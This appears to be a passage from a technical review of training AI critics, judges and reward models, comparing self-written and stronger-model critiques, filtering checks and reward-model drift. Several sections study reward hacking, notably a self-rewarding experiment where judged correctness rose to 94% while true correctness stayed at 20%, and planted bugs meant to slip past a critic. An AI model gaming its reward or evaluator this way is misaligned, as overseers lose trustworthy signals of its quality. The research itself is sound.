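When a student model solves math problems, developers can compare its answers with the known ones. A critic is harder to grade because it writes about another model's answer, and no answer key contains the right critique. Developers have to choose the source of the flawed answers, the source of the critiques, and how to check whether a critique is good enough to learn from. Papers usually emphasize the source of the critiques, with phrases such as "self-generated" or "without stronger supervision". They give less attention to the check, although it seems to matter at least as much in most experiments.

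### Human critiques and planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained critics to imitate human critiques of mostly model-written summaries, treating a critique as good because a person had written it. The model's critiques helped readers find flaws that someone else had deliberately hidden in summaries, raising the share found from 27% to 45%.

The critiques were less useful for rewriting. In these 2022 experiments, a model that used its own critique to rewrite its summary seemed to beat one that rewrote without a critique only if it sampled several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. It had learned to give these scores from human ratings. Writing eight new versions without any critique and choosing the best may have worked better still.

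The contractors who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues tried to confirm that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Inserting bugs by hand creates an input shift, because a person trying to hide a bug chooses different ones from those a language model makes by accident. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than the natural ones in the test set.

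Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. An input shift could have caused the drop, but so could the choice of natural bugs, all of which a person had already caught.

Removing the inserted bugs from training made the critics much worse on both kinds of bug, according to an automated evaluation with GPT-4. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics got worse because the reward model learned from these noisier ratings. At their budget, training on somewhat unnatural mistakes worked better than training on natural ones that were harder to check.

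### Corrections that go out of date

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that input shift can arise even when a model learns from its own mistakes. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning on stored examples. They had the model attempt each problem several times, checked the attempts against known answers, and trained the model to write a right attempt after reading a wrong one.

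As training went on, the model got better at correcting the stored attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Its first attempts had changed, so the stored mistakes no longer matched the ones it made. Fine-tuned models also tended to learn to change little or nothing, which is safe when many first attempts are already right.

SCoRe samples both attempts at a problem from the current model throughout training and gives extra reward when the second corrects the first. On-policy distillation similarly trains on text from the current student, but in SCoRe the mistakes being corrected must also come from the current model.

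### Self-written critiques with a solution in view

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approves wrong solutions when it has to criticise them unaided. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, therefore let the model see a correct solution while it writes its training critiques. Their method, SCRIT, has four steps:

1. Seven other models each solve 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers. A problem stays in the set only if it has at least one right solution and one wrong one.
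2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads a solution next to a different, correct solution to the same problem. It notes the key ideas, checks the first solution step by step until it finds an error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution.
3. The same model reads the corrected solution without the reference. SCRIT keeps the critique only if the model finds no error in the correction.
4. The model trains on the remaining critiques, with the reference solution removed from its input.

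SCRIT uses known answers to determine which solutions can serve as references, but in the final filter, the model itself judges whether its correction succeeds. About 51% of critiques passed this filter, ranging from 92% on the school problems of GSM8K to 27% on olympiad problems. The filter mainly targets critiques that approve every step but reject the final answer. The model sometimes writes these because the reference solution it is shown has a different answer.

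One model wrote all the critiques, so the experiments show how much the reference and the filter contribute. Correction accuracy is the share of solutions that are right after the critic corrects them. F1 combines accuracy at locating the first error in wrong solutions with accuracy at approving right ones.

| Critiques used in training | Correction accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
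| 170,000, written without a reference | About 55.1 | About 38.7 |
| 170,000, written with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |
| 10,000, written with a reference | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 10,000, written with a reference but not filtered | 56.0 | 37.2 |

At the larger size, the reference accounts for 3.2 of the 5.3 points gained in correction accuracy and 6.4 of the 7.3 points gained in F1. At the smaller size, F1 improved only with the filter on. A model can therefore learn a good deal about criticism from its own critiques, but mostly by using information that it won't have later.

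Tang and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of the OpenAI approach, in which the model itself inserted bugs into correct solutions. Correction accuracy fell to 49.0%, below that of the untrained model. The bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. OpenAI's contractors had worked to make their bugs subtle, which may explain why inserting bugs worked for OpenAI but not for Tang and colleagues.

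Which model wrote the flawed solutions made little difference. With solutions from just one of the seven models, correction accuracy was between 55.9% and 56.5%, compared with 56.8% for all seven. But the critic was not one of the seven, and it improved least on its own solutions, from 61.7% to 62.9%, compared with 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately incorrect ones. This could be partly because it has trouble seeing its own errors, though there was also less room to improve, since OpenAI's o1-mini reached only 65.8% on the critic's own solutions.

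### A larger model first, then the critic's own text

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic first on a stronger model's critiques and then on its own. The flawed answers for the first stage came from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have labelled every step as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued each step, then tried 16 times to write a deeper critique that either checked the step by another method or criticised the first critique. Yang and colleagues kept a deeper critique only if its verdict matched the human label. Qwen then merged the two critiques into one text, and the smaller critic learned from about 4,500 such texts.

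These reviews were better than the teacher's usual ones. The set includes 4,100 wrong steps, and the teacher's first critique missed the error in 565 (14%) of them. Without the human labels, developers would not have known which critiques to replace.

In the second stage, the small critic wrote its own critiques and received a reward of 1 if it correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly found no errors, and 0 otherwise. The labels came either from people or from an automatic procedure that cuts a solution off after each step and has a model finish it many times. A step counts as the first error if more than half of the attempts from each earlier step succeed, but none succeed from that step or any later one.

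| Critic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 34.1 |
| After learning from the larger model's critiques | 54.1 |
| The larger model itself | 54.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with 14,200 automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with 40,700 human labels | 67.1 |

Imitating its teacher brought the critic almost exactly to the teacher's level, and training on its own critiques took it well past that. The second improvement can't be credited to self-written text alone, because this stage also added many more labels. The main comparison doesn't include a critic trained with reinforcement learning alone, so how much the teacher's critiques contributed to the final score is also unclear. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size that wasn't trained specifically as a critic, scored 63.4. Some of what DeepCritic learned may therefore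 be how to reason at length in general.

The trained critic also helped a much larger model. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised its answers using the critiques, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 77% to 82%.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so training doesn't directly correct a bad explanation. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a solution claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ after division by 5 gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This is false for n = 0, where the product is 2 but the remainder of 2² is 4. The trained critic called the pattern correct and placed the first error in the following step.

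### Rewards for the verdict and for the correction

A critic can also be rewarded for helping another model fix its answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to work with an actor, a model that answers a question, reads the critique and then revises its answer. Both started from the same base model, and the actor stayed fixed while the critic learned. In the first experiments, an instruction-tuned model of the same size wrote the critic's starting examples, and the critic then learned from its own critiques. No stronger model took part, but every reward depended on the known answers.

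Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was right, which made it too cautious. The 3-billion-parameter actor already got 66% of the school problems right, so a critic that approved everything would earn a reward about two-thirds of the time without finding any errors. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

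Their solution was to train the verdict first. In stage one, the reward is

r_verdict = 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer is right, and 0 otherwise

In stage two, it is

r = r_revision + 0.2 · r_verdict

where r_revision is 1 if the revised answer is right. Both stages also include a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the critic. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on those of its own critiques that led to a right revision, and CTRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the revision.

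| Training of the critic | Right after revision, 3B | Right verdicts, 3B | Right after revision, 7B | Right verdicts, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | | 45.7 | |
| Fixed set of critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| STaR | 44.4 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 69.7 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The critics in the last three rows learn from their own critiques, but they differ in what counts as a good critique. Moving from STaR to Critique-RL raised accuracy after revision by just over 4 points and the share of correct verdicts by nearly 16 points. Different training algorithms may explain some of these gains. In a narrower test on the 3B critic, removing the stage-two terms meant to keep verdicts accurate lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.3% and correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%.

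In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of judging critiques without known answers. Four Llama models wrote the original answers, and each of five critics wrote four critiques of every answer. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in both methods. In the first, it picked the better critique from each pair. In the second, the Llama model that wrote the answer revised it five times for each critique, and the judge rated only the revisions, deciding whether each was better than the original.

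On new questions, GPT-4 compared revised answers with the originals, counting ties as half a win. Averaged over the five critics, revisions won 70.7% of the time before training, 73.3% after training on the judge's preferences between critiques, and 81.0% after training on the results of the revisions. The test favours training on revision results because it measures almost exactly what that method optimises. The two methods also used different loss functions. But Yu and colleagues also report higher accuracy from training on revision results on benchmarks with known answers. A strong judge may be better at recognising an improved answer than at predicting which critique will improve it.

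### The same student with two authors

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of a model's own critiques with a stronger model's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered mathematics problems and then criticised its own answers. A filter kept only the critiques that ended with the known correct answer. The best mixture of critiques had about twice as many that fixed wrong answers as confirmed right ones.

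For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same student on critiques from DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model the student was distilled from. They also trained it on ordinary solutions from each of the two models. The scores below are for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For the last column, the trained model critiqued and corrected answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 23.3% of which were already correct.

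| Training data | Average accuracy when solving | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Right after correcting another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 83.3 | 20.0 |
| Own solutions | 57.9 | 86.7 | |
| R1's solutions | 59.2 | 86.7 | |
| Own critiques | 60.2 | 86.7 | 33.3 |
| R1's critiques | 60.2 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Own critiques, then reinforcement learning | 63.1 | | 50.0 |

The two sets of critiques improved problem solving equally. R1's critiques produced the better critic, but the 6.7-point difference is only two problems out of 30. The two sets may also differ in more than who wrote the critiques, because it's unclear from the description of the R1 set whether R1 wrote the answers too.

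The last row shows a larger improvement with self-written text, but a stronger model helped in that stage too. A large model such as GPT-4o scored the student's reflections from 0 to 10 for qualities such as truthfulness and precision. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter student, combining this score with the known answers worked better than using either alone.

All the critics did worse at correcting another model's attempts than at solving the problems from scratch. The critic trained on its own critiques solved 60.2% of the problems from scratch, but ended with a right answer for only 33.3% after reading the other model's attempt. Seeing a wrong solution probably pulled the critic toward it, and training on its own critiques or the stronger model's did not fully prevent this.

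### When the critic is the weaker model

If checking critiques well matters more than having a strong model write them, even a weak model's critiques should be useful. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Phi-4-14B answered questions, Phi-4-mini-instruct (3.8 billion parameters) criticised the answers, and Phi-4-14B revised them. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The scores are pass@16, the share of questions that the model got right at least once in 16 tries.

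| Method | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model without a critic | 83.84 | 77.82 |
| Separate critique for every answer | 90.40 | 90.76 |
| One of the best critiques, used for all 16 answers | 92.42 | 90.94 |
| One random critique, used for all 16 answers | 87.37 | 88.54 |
| One of the worst critiques, used for all 16 answers | 83.33 | 87.99 |

The critiques raised pass@16 on GPQA from 83.84% to 90.40%, a gain of about 13 questions. Accuracy on a single try rose only from 50.51% to 51.99%, so the critiques mostly helped the model get a right answer at least once in 16 tries. The strong model did slightly worse with the worst critiques than with none.

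Jin and colleagues identified the best and worst critiques using the known answers. Where possible, the best critique for a question was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst was one that had done the opposite. Developers can't select critiques this way when they don't know the answer to a question. On a multiple-choice test, a critique can also do well just by naming the right option.

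Part of the improvement may depend little on the critiques' content. A random critique, usually written about a different attempt at the same question, still produced more than half of the gain on GPQA. On IFEval, even the worst critiques produced about four-fifths of the gain. A second try may be enough to fix many mistakes. The comparison does not include revisions the strong model made without a critique, although Saunders and colleagues had already found such revisions hard to beat.

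The training experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic. The strong model answered 129 GPQA questions, read the critiques and revised its answers. A critique stayed in the training set only if the revised answer was correct and the critique met a written standard for relevance and usefulness. The strong model then learned through self-distillation, in which only its teacher copy saw the critique.

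Average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best round of training, but fell to 39.3% by the last. Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models when reliable labels are unavailable, yet its filter uses known correct answers. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a weak critic can add something useful when developers already have the correct answers.

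### The author's share and the check's share

A short calculation shows why the author can matter a lot in one experiment and very little in another. Let p be the share of an author's critiques that are sound. Let a be the probability that the check keeps a sound critique, and b the probability that it keeps an unsound one. The share of sound critiques in the training set is then

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

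Suppose that 20% of a critic's own critiques are sound, compared with 60% of a stronger model's.

| Check | a | b | Sound critiques in the critic's own set | Sound critiques in the stronger model's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.5 | 31% | 73% |
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.05 | 82% | 96% |

Strictly checking critiques removes most of the difference between those a critic writes itself and those a stronger model writes. This fits the small gap between self-written and R1-written critiques, both of which had been filtered using known answers.

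No published experiment varies several critique authors and several checks together, so we can't always tell how much of a gain came from the author and how much from the check. Some partial comparisons are possible, with effects measured as differences in percentage points.

| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Author: the student or DeepSeek-R1 | 0 in solving, +6.7 in correcting |
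| Tang and colleagues | Check: the model's approval of its correction, or none | +0.8 in correcting, +3.0 in F1 |
| Xi and colleagues | Check: verdict terms in stage two, or none | +1.3 in accuracy, +5.1 in right verdicts |
| Yu and colleagues | Check: the judge compares revisions or critiques | +7.6 in how often revisions win |
| Jin and colleagues | Selection: best or worst critique by the same author | +9.1 in pass@16 on GPQA |

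DeepCritic doesn't fit in this table because the model writing its critiques and the check on them changed at the same time. Of its 33-point gain, 20 points came while it learned from a larger model's filtered critiques and 13 while it learned from its own critiques with human labels. SCRIT's reference solutions are also a separate case, because they helped the same model write better critiques, which raises p without a stronger model.

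Who writes the critiques matters most when the student almost never writes the kind it needs. If a reviewer notices the /safedir_old problem in 5% of its attempts, there is a 56% chance that 16 attempts will include at least one good critique (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If it notices the problem in only 0.1% of attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and there will usually be no good critique to keep, even with a perfect check. SCRIT's pass rate of 27% on olympiad problems suggests that self-written data can drift toward problems the critic already handles well.

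How well the check works depends partly on the model that revises the answer. A strong code writer may fix the path check after reading only "look at this again", so both the vague critique and the precise one pass, and b is high. Running the revised code on /safedir_old/notes.txt would show that the bug is gone, but not that the critique had identified it. Comparing the result with a revision made without a critique would give a better estimate of what the critique contributed.

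For a code reviewer, this favours training on a stronger model's critiques for the kinds of bug that the reviewer almost never finds, and on its own critiques for the rest. Both sets of critiques should pass the same tests. If the budget allows only one improvement, better tests are probably a safer choice than a better teacher, because they improve the data from either model.

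## Whose outputs should a judge or reward model learn to score?

A person can ignore a bad review, but a model trained on a reward model's scores, the writer, learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. A reward model that outputs a single number has no prefix shift, so the main question is whose answers it learned to score.

### Why a reward model goes stale

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons. An initial writer produces two answers to each request, a person picks the better one, and the reward model learns scores that make the person's choices likely. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

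σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and R is the score. If a sound path check scores 0.9 and the unsafe one 0.1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the sound one is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69.

Reinforcement learning then trains the writer to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the initial writer. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting shift as an exponential tilting. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's initial probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored answer by e⁵ ≈ 148. Overrated answers can therefore dominate the writer's output even if scoring mistakes are rare.

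Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons of the initial writer's answers may not prevent this problem. It arises when the answers being scored shift away from those used in training and the reward model is too limited to fit every kind of answer.

Suppose a reward model can learn only one rule about comments in code, either "more is better" or "fewer is better". People prefer more comments in lightly commented ("light") functions and fewer in heavily commented ("heavy") ones. The initial writer produces light functions 90% of the time, so 81% of its pairs contain two light functions, 1% contain two heavy ones and 18% contain one of each. If people choose the heavier function in half of the mixed pairs, "more is better" is right for 81% + 9% = 90% of pairs, so the reward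 model learns it. Training then pushes the writer to add comments until 90% of its functions are heavy. The rule is now right for only 1% + 9% = 10% of pairs, but further comparisons from the initial writer would still favor it. A more flexible reward model could learn both rules, although it would still see few pairs of heavy functions.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The obvious remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current writer's answers, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to pairs that the current writer would be likely to produce. Write π₁ for the initial writer, π_i for the current one, s for the request, and a_w and a_l for the winning and losing answers. The weight of a pair is

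w = [ π_i(a_w|s) · π_i(a_l|s) ] / [ π₁(a_w|s) · π₁(a_l|s) ]

and the reward model minimises the average of

−w · log σ( R(s, a_w) − R(s, a_l) )

The probability that a person prefers a_w cancels out of the weight because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers.

In the comments example, a pair of heavy functions has a weight of (0.9/0.1)² = 81, a pair of light ones has (0.1/0.9)² ≈ 0.012, and a mixed pair has 1. After weighting, heavy pairs count for 81% of the total, light pairs for 1% and mixed pairs for 18%, the same shares as in fresh pairs from the current writer. The reward model switches to "fewer is better" and is right 90% of the time. But with 1,000 comparisons, the 10 heavy pairs carry 81% of the weight, so a few unusual choices among them could decide the result.

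For real text the weights are far more extreme, because each one is a product of ratios for every token. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001. If the current writer gives each of the 100 tokens in a pair 2.7 times its old probability, the raw weight is about e¹⁰⁰, and raising it to that power reduces it to about 1.1. They also tested a second adjustment that limits large weights, but it made almost no difference.

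The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained a smaller one on its choices, refitting the smaller model after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the large reward model chose the trained writer's answer over a reference answer.

| Writer and task | Reward model fitted once | Refitted once | Refitted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
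| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. Besides refitting the reward model, the method also changes the training penalty. Ordinary training penalises distance from the initial writer, which keeps answers in the region where the reward model is accurate. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues measure that distance from the current writer instead. In a separate single-run test on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain may therefore come from letting the writer move further, which would make sense given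 how flat the weights are. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

### Matching domains or collecting new labels

Reweighting needs old answers that resemble the new ones, and the initial writer's probability for each. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method for using labelled answers from one domain and only unlabelled answers from another. A language model turns each request and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. One part of the network learns to score the labelled answers. Another learns to tell the two domains apart, while the language model learns embeddings that make this as hard as possible. This is meant to make a scoring rule learned on the labelled domain work on both.

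Their theoretical bound is

error on new domain ≤ error on labelled domain + (K/2) · W₁

where K limits how sharply scores can change between similar texts, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the texts of one domain would have to move to match the other's. DIAL tries to make both terms on the right small. The table compares it with a reward model trained only on the labelled domain and one trained on labels from the new domain. The last row is a rank correlation and the others are accuracies.

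| From labelled domain to new domain | Labelled domain only | DIAL | Labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to noisy internet posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL nearly closed the gap between languages, where an answer that is good in one should be good in the other. It closed much less of the gap on essays, where two simpler baselines reached the same correlation. Wu and Choudhury did not test it on a writer that changes during training, which may be a harder case. DIAL can make two sets of embeddings look alike without matching good answers in one set to good answers in the other. In the comments example, it could carry "more is better" over to the heavy functions, where the rule is wrong.

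If a test or known answer can supply labels, developers can update the reward model on the writer's latest answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) does this and adjusts the weights of the answers, because easy questions soon produce almost only right ones. If 90% of the answers to a question are right, each right answer has a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one a weight of 0.9, so both groups count equally. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use the writer's own answers. It proves that, under certain conditions, a training step that raises the score also moves the writer toward answers on which the reward model does badly. The writer's latest answers are then good examples for correcting the reward model.

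### Accuracy on whose answers?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Other models wrote those answers, so the benchmark may reveal little about how well the reward model scores answers from the writer it will train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference by training five reward models for a Pythia-2.8B writer, varying the share of training pairs that came from this writer. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers. A strong reward model labeled every pair and served as the true reward.

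| Reward model | Accuracy on the writer's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the writer | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True ranking with the scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

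Of the five trained models, the one that never saw the writer's answers scores highest on the benchmark but is the least accurate on the answers it has to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising but the true reward stalls or falls. A mixture looks like the best choice here, because replacing a quarter of the writer's pairs with UltraFeedback pairs raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by about ten points and lowered it on the writer's own answers by only 0.4 points.

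Accuracy on the right answers is still not enough to predict how fast the writer will improve. Reinforcement learning encourages an answer in proportion to how far its score is above the average for that request, so the scores also need to differ. Reward variance measures how much they differ across the answers the writer is likely to give. Suppose three versions of a function have true qualities of 0, 0.8 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is right, but the best version is only 0.01 above average, so training barely encourages it. Another scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. It ranks the last two wrongly, but training on its scores quickly moves the writer away from the worthless version. This advantage is temporary, because with enough training the writer would settle on the second-best version.

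Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/∛(variance). Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. In their experiments, they put all the reward models on a common scale, so multiplying every score by a constant would not help. The writer improved much more slowly when trained on the squeezed version of the true reward than on less accurate reward models. In the first few epochs (passes through the training requests), even the true reward did worse than some learned ones.

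After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the writer's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures cover only a handful of reward models, including the deliberately squeezed one, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. In the five trained models, accuracy on the writer's answers and reward variance also rise together, so it is hard to say which matters more.

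A second experiment used four public reward models and several writers. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score gave the scores with the highest variance for every writer. The scores it gave also rose the most during training, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model differed from writer to writer, so no single ranking of the models could have identified it. Accuracy matters more if the overseer only picks the best of several finished answers, because the size of the gaps between scores is then irrelevant. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that task.

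### Judges that write reasoning

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict needs examples of reasoning to learn from. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) trained one judge on human ratings and a model's reconstruction of the reasoning behind them, and another on the ratings alone. The judge trained only on ratings did slightly worse overall than the untrained model. People rarely write out their reasoning when they label data, so the examples usually have to come from the judge itself or from a stronger model.

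*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several judges that learn from their own text. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes several answers, scores them and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. In Meta-Rewarding, the model also compares its own judgements, so it learns to judge as well as to answer. Self-Taught Evaluators start with human-written instructions and construct a better and a worse answer to each. The judge then writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the method keeps only the reasoning whose verdict picks the better answer. For the path check, developers could construct such a pair by asking for one version that compares only the start of the path.

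The label for a constructed pair comes from how the answers were made, whereas a self-rewarding model's labels come from its own judgments. Zhou (2026, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics using their own verdicts as the reward, with their written reasoning suppressed. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at 20%.

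In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on judgements, including the reasoning, written by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model judged answers in public preference data and model outputs on benchmarks such as GSM8K, and they kept the judgements whose verdicts matched the human label or the known answer. They also added general instruction data, some pairs that differed in style, and an extra loss on the verdict token. The 7B model's score rose from 79.7% to 91.0% on RewardBench and from 23.2% to 63.1% on JudgeBench, two tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The initial JudgeBench score was below the roughly 50% that guessing should give, so some of that gain may come from more consistent or readable verdicts.

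Self-Taught Evaluators and CompassJudger-2 use much the same filter. It is weak when only two verdicts are possible, because about half of all guesses pass.

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy distillation to judges. They first used reinforcement learning to train three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, rewarding each for correct verdicts. A new judge of the same size then wrote its own judgements, and the specialist for that subject scored every token. The table shows average scores for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, across the mathematics, code and safety parts tested in each benchmark. The scores differ from Zhang and colleagues' because the test set-ups were different.

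| Judge | Training text | Feedback | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 65.1 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| CompassJudger-2 | Mostly the 72B model's | Filter on verdicts | 69.0 | 88.1 | 61.4 | 62.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects | Its own | Right or wrong verdict | 70.1 | 89.1 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| RM-OPD | Its own | Specialists' probabilities | 71.6 | 91.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
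| The three specialists, each on its subject | Their own | Right or wrong verdict | 72.6 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 69.7 |

The judge trained on its own text with simple right-or-wrong feedback performed about as well as the one distilled from a model ten times its size. RM-OPD did better than both without a larger teacher, but it was specialised for the tested subjects, while CompassJudger-2 was meant to be a general judge. Su and colleagues also left out of their main comparisons a judge trained on text written by the same specialists. Their results therefore support specialist feedback over mixed reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the judge has to write its own training text.

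Mathematics judgements were so long that they made up 63% of the tokens, and not correcting for this lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. Giving the specialists written criteria that the student did not see raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, and judgements grew from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens.

A judge may need very little text from a stronger model if it already has most of the ability to judge. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B to predict how an outside judge would score their answers. Training on 160 examples labelled by GPT-5.4 improved the predictions on three benchmarks, and the predictions also agreed with scores from Claude and Gemini. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with gold labels, because a student can inherit its teacher's biases.

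### Frozen and moving judges

When one model both writes and judges, developers have to decide whether the judge should change as the writer learns. Stranges and Yang (2026) tried both options in *What Is Missing*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered general questions, and a judge wrote what each answer lacked. The judge was either the original model, kept frozen, or the current version of the writer. A separate program measured how similar each answer was to its criticism, and the writer learned to prefer the answer with the higher similarity.

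With the frozen judge, the trained model beat the original in 52.0% of 1,000 comparisons, against 51.3% with the moving judge. Ordinary scores from 1 to 10 gave 50.1%, and a random judge gave 49.9%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be chance, and Stranges and Yang report no statistically significant differences. The training loss fell more with the frozen judge. Stranges and Yang suggest that a frozen judge keeps the same standards, while a moving judge changes the target whenever the writer changes, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

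The moving judge in that experiment never received any training in judging and changed only as a side effect of learning to write. *J-Zero*, by Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), updates a separate judge on purpose. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, the Challenger, learns to write tasks on which the other copy, the Solver, scores badly. The Solver learns to answer them, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers. The reward model then trains on two kinds of pair whose labels do not depend on its own scores:

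- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the Solver's answer in one attempt.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked these labels. It agreed with the first kind 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both copies. It agreed with the second kind 21% of the time in the first round, more than half the time from the fourth round, and about 70% to 80% later. Most labels of the second kind were probably wrong early on, so developers copying the method might do better to leave those pairs out for the first three rounds.

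With a frozen reward model, the Solver kept pace with the jointly trained version for about three rounds, then stopped improving. It finished at 52.7 on tasks with checkable answers and 16.4 on open-ended ones, compared with 54.4 and 20.8 when the reward model also learned. The system relies on outside data more than its name suggests, since its reward model was trained on preferences before the first round. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, a 2025 paper on a judge that checks short stretches of reasoning, also reports consistent gains from updating the judge along with the writer.

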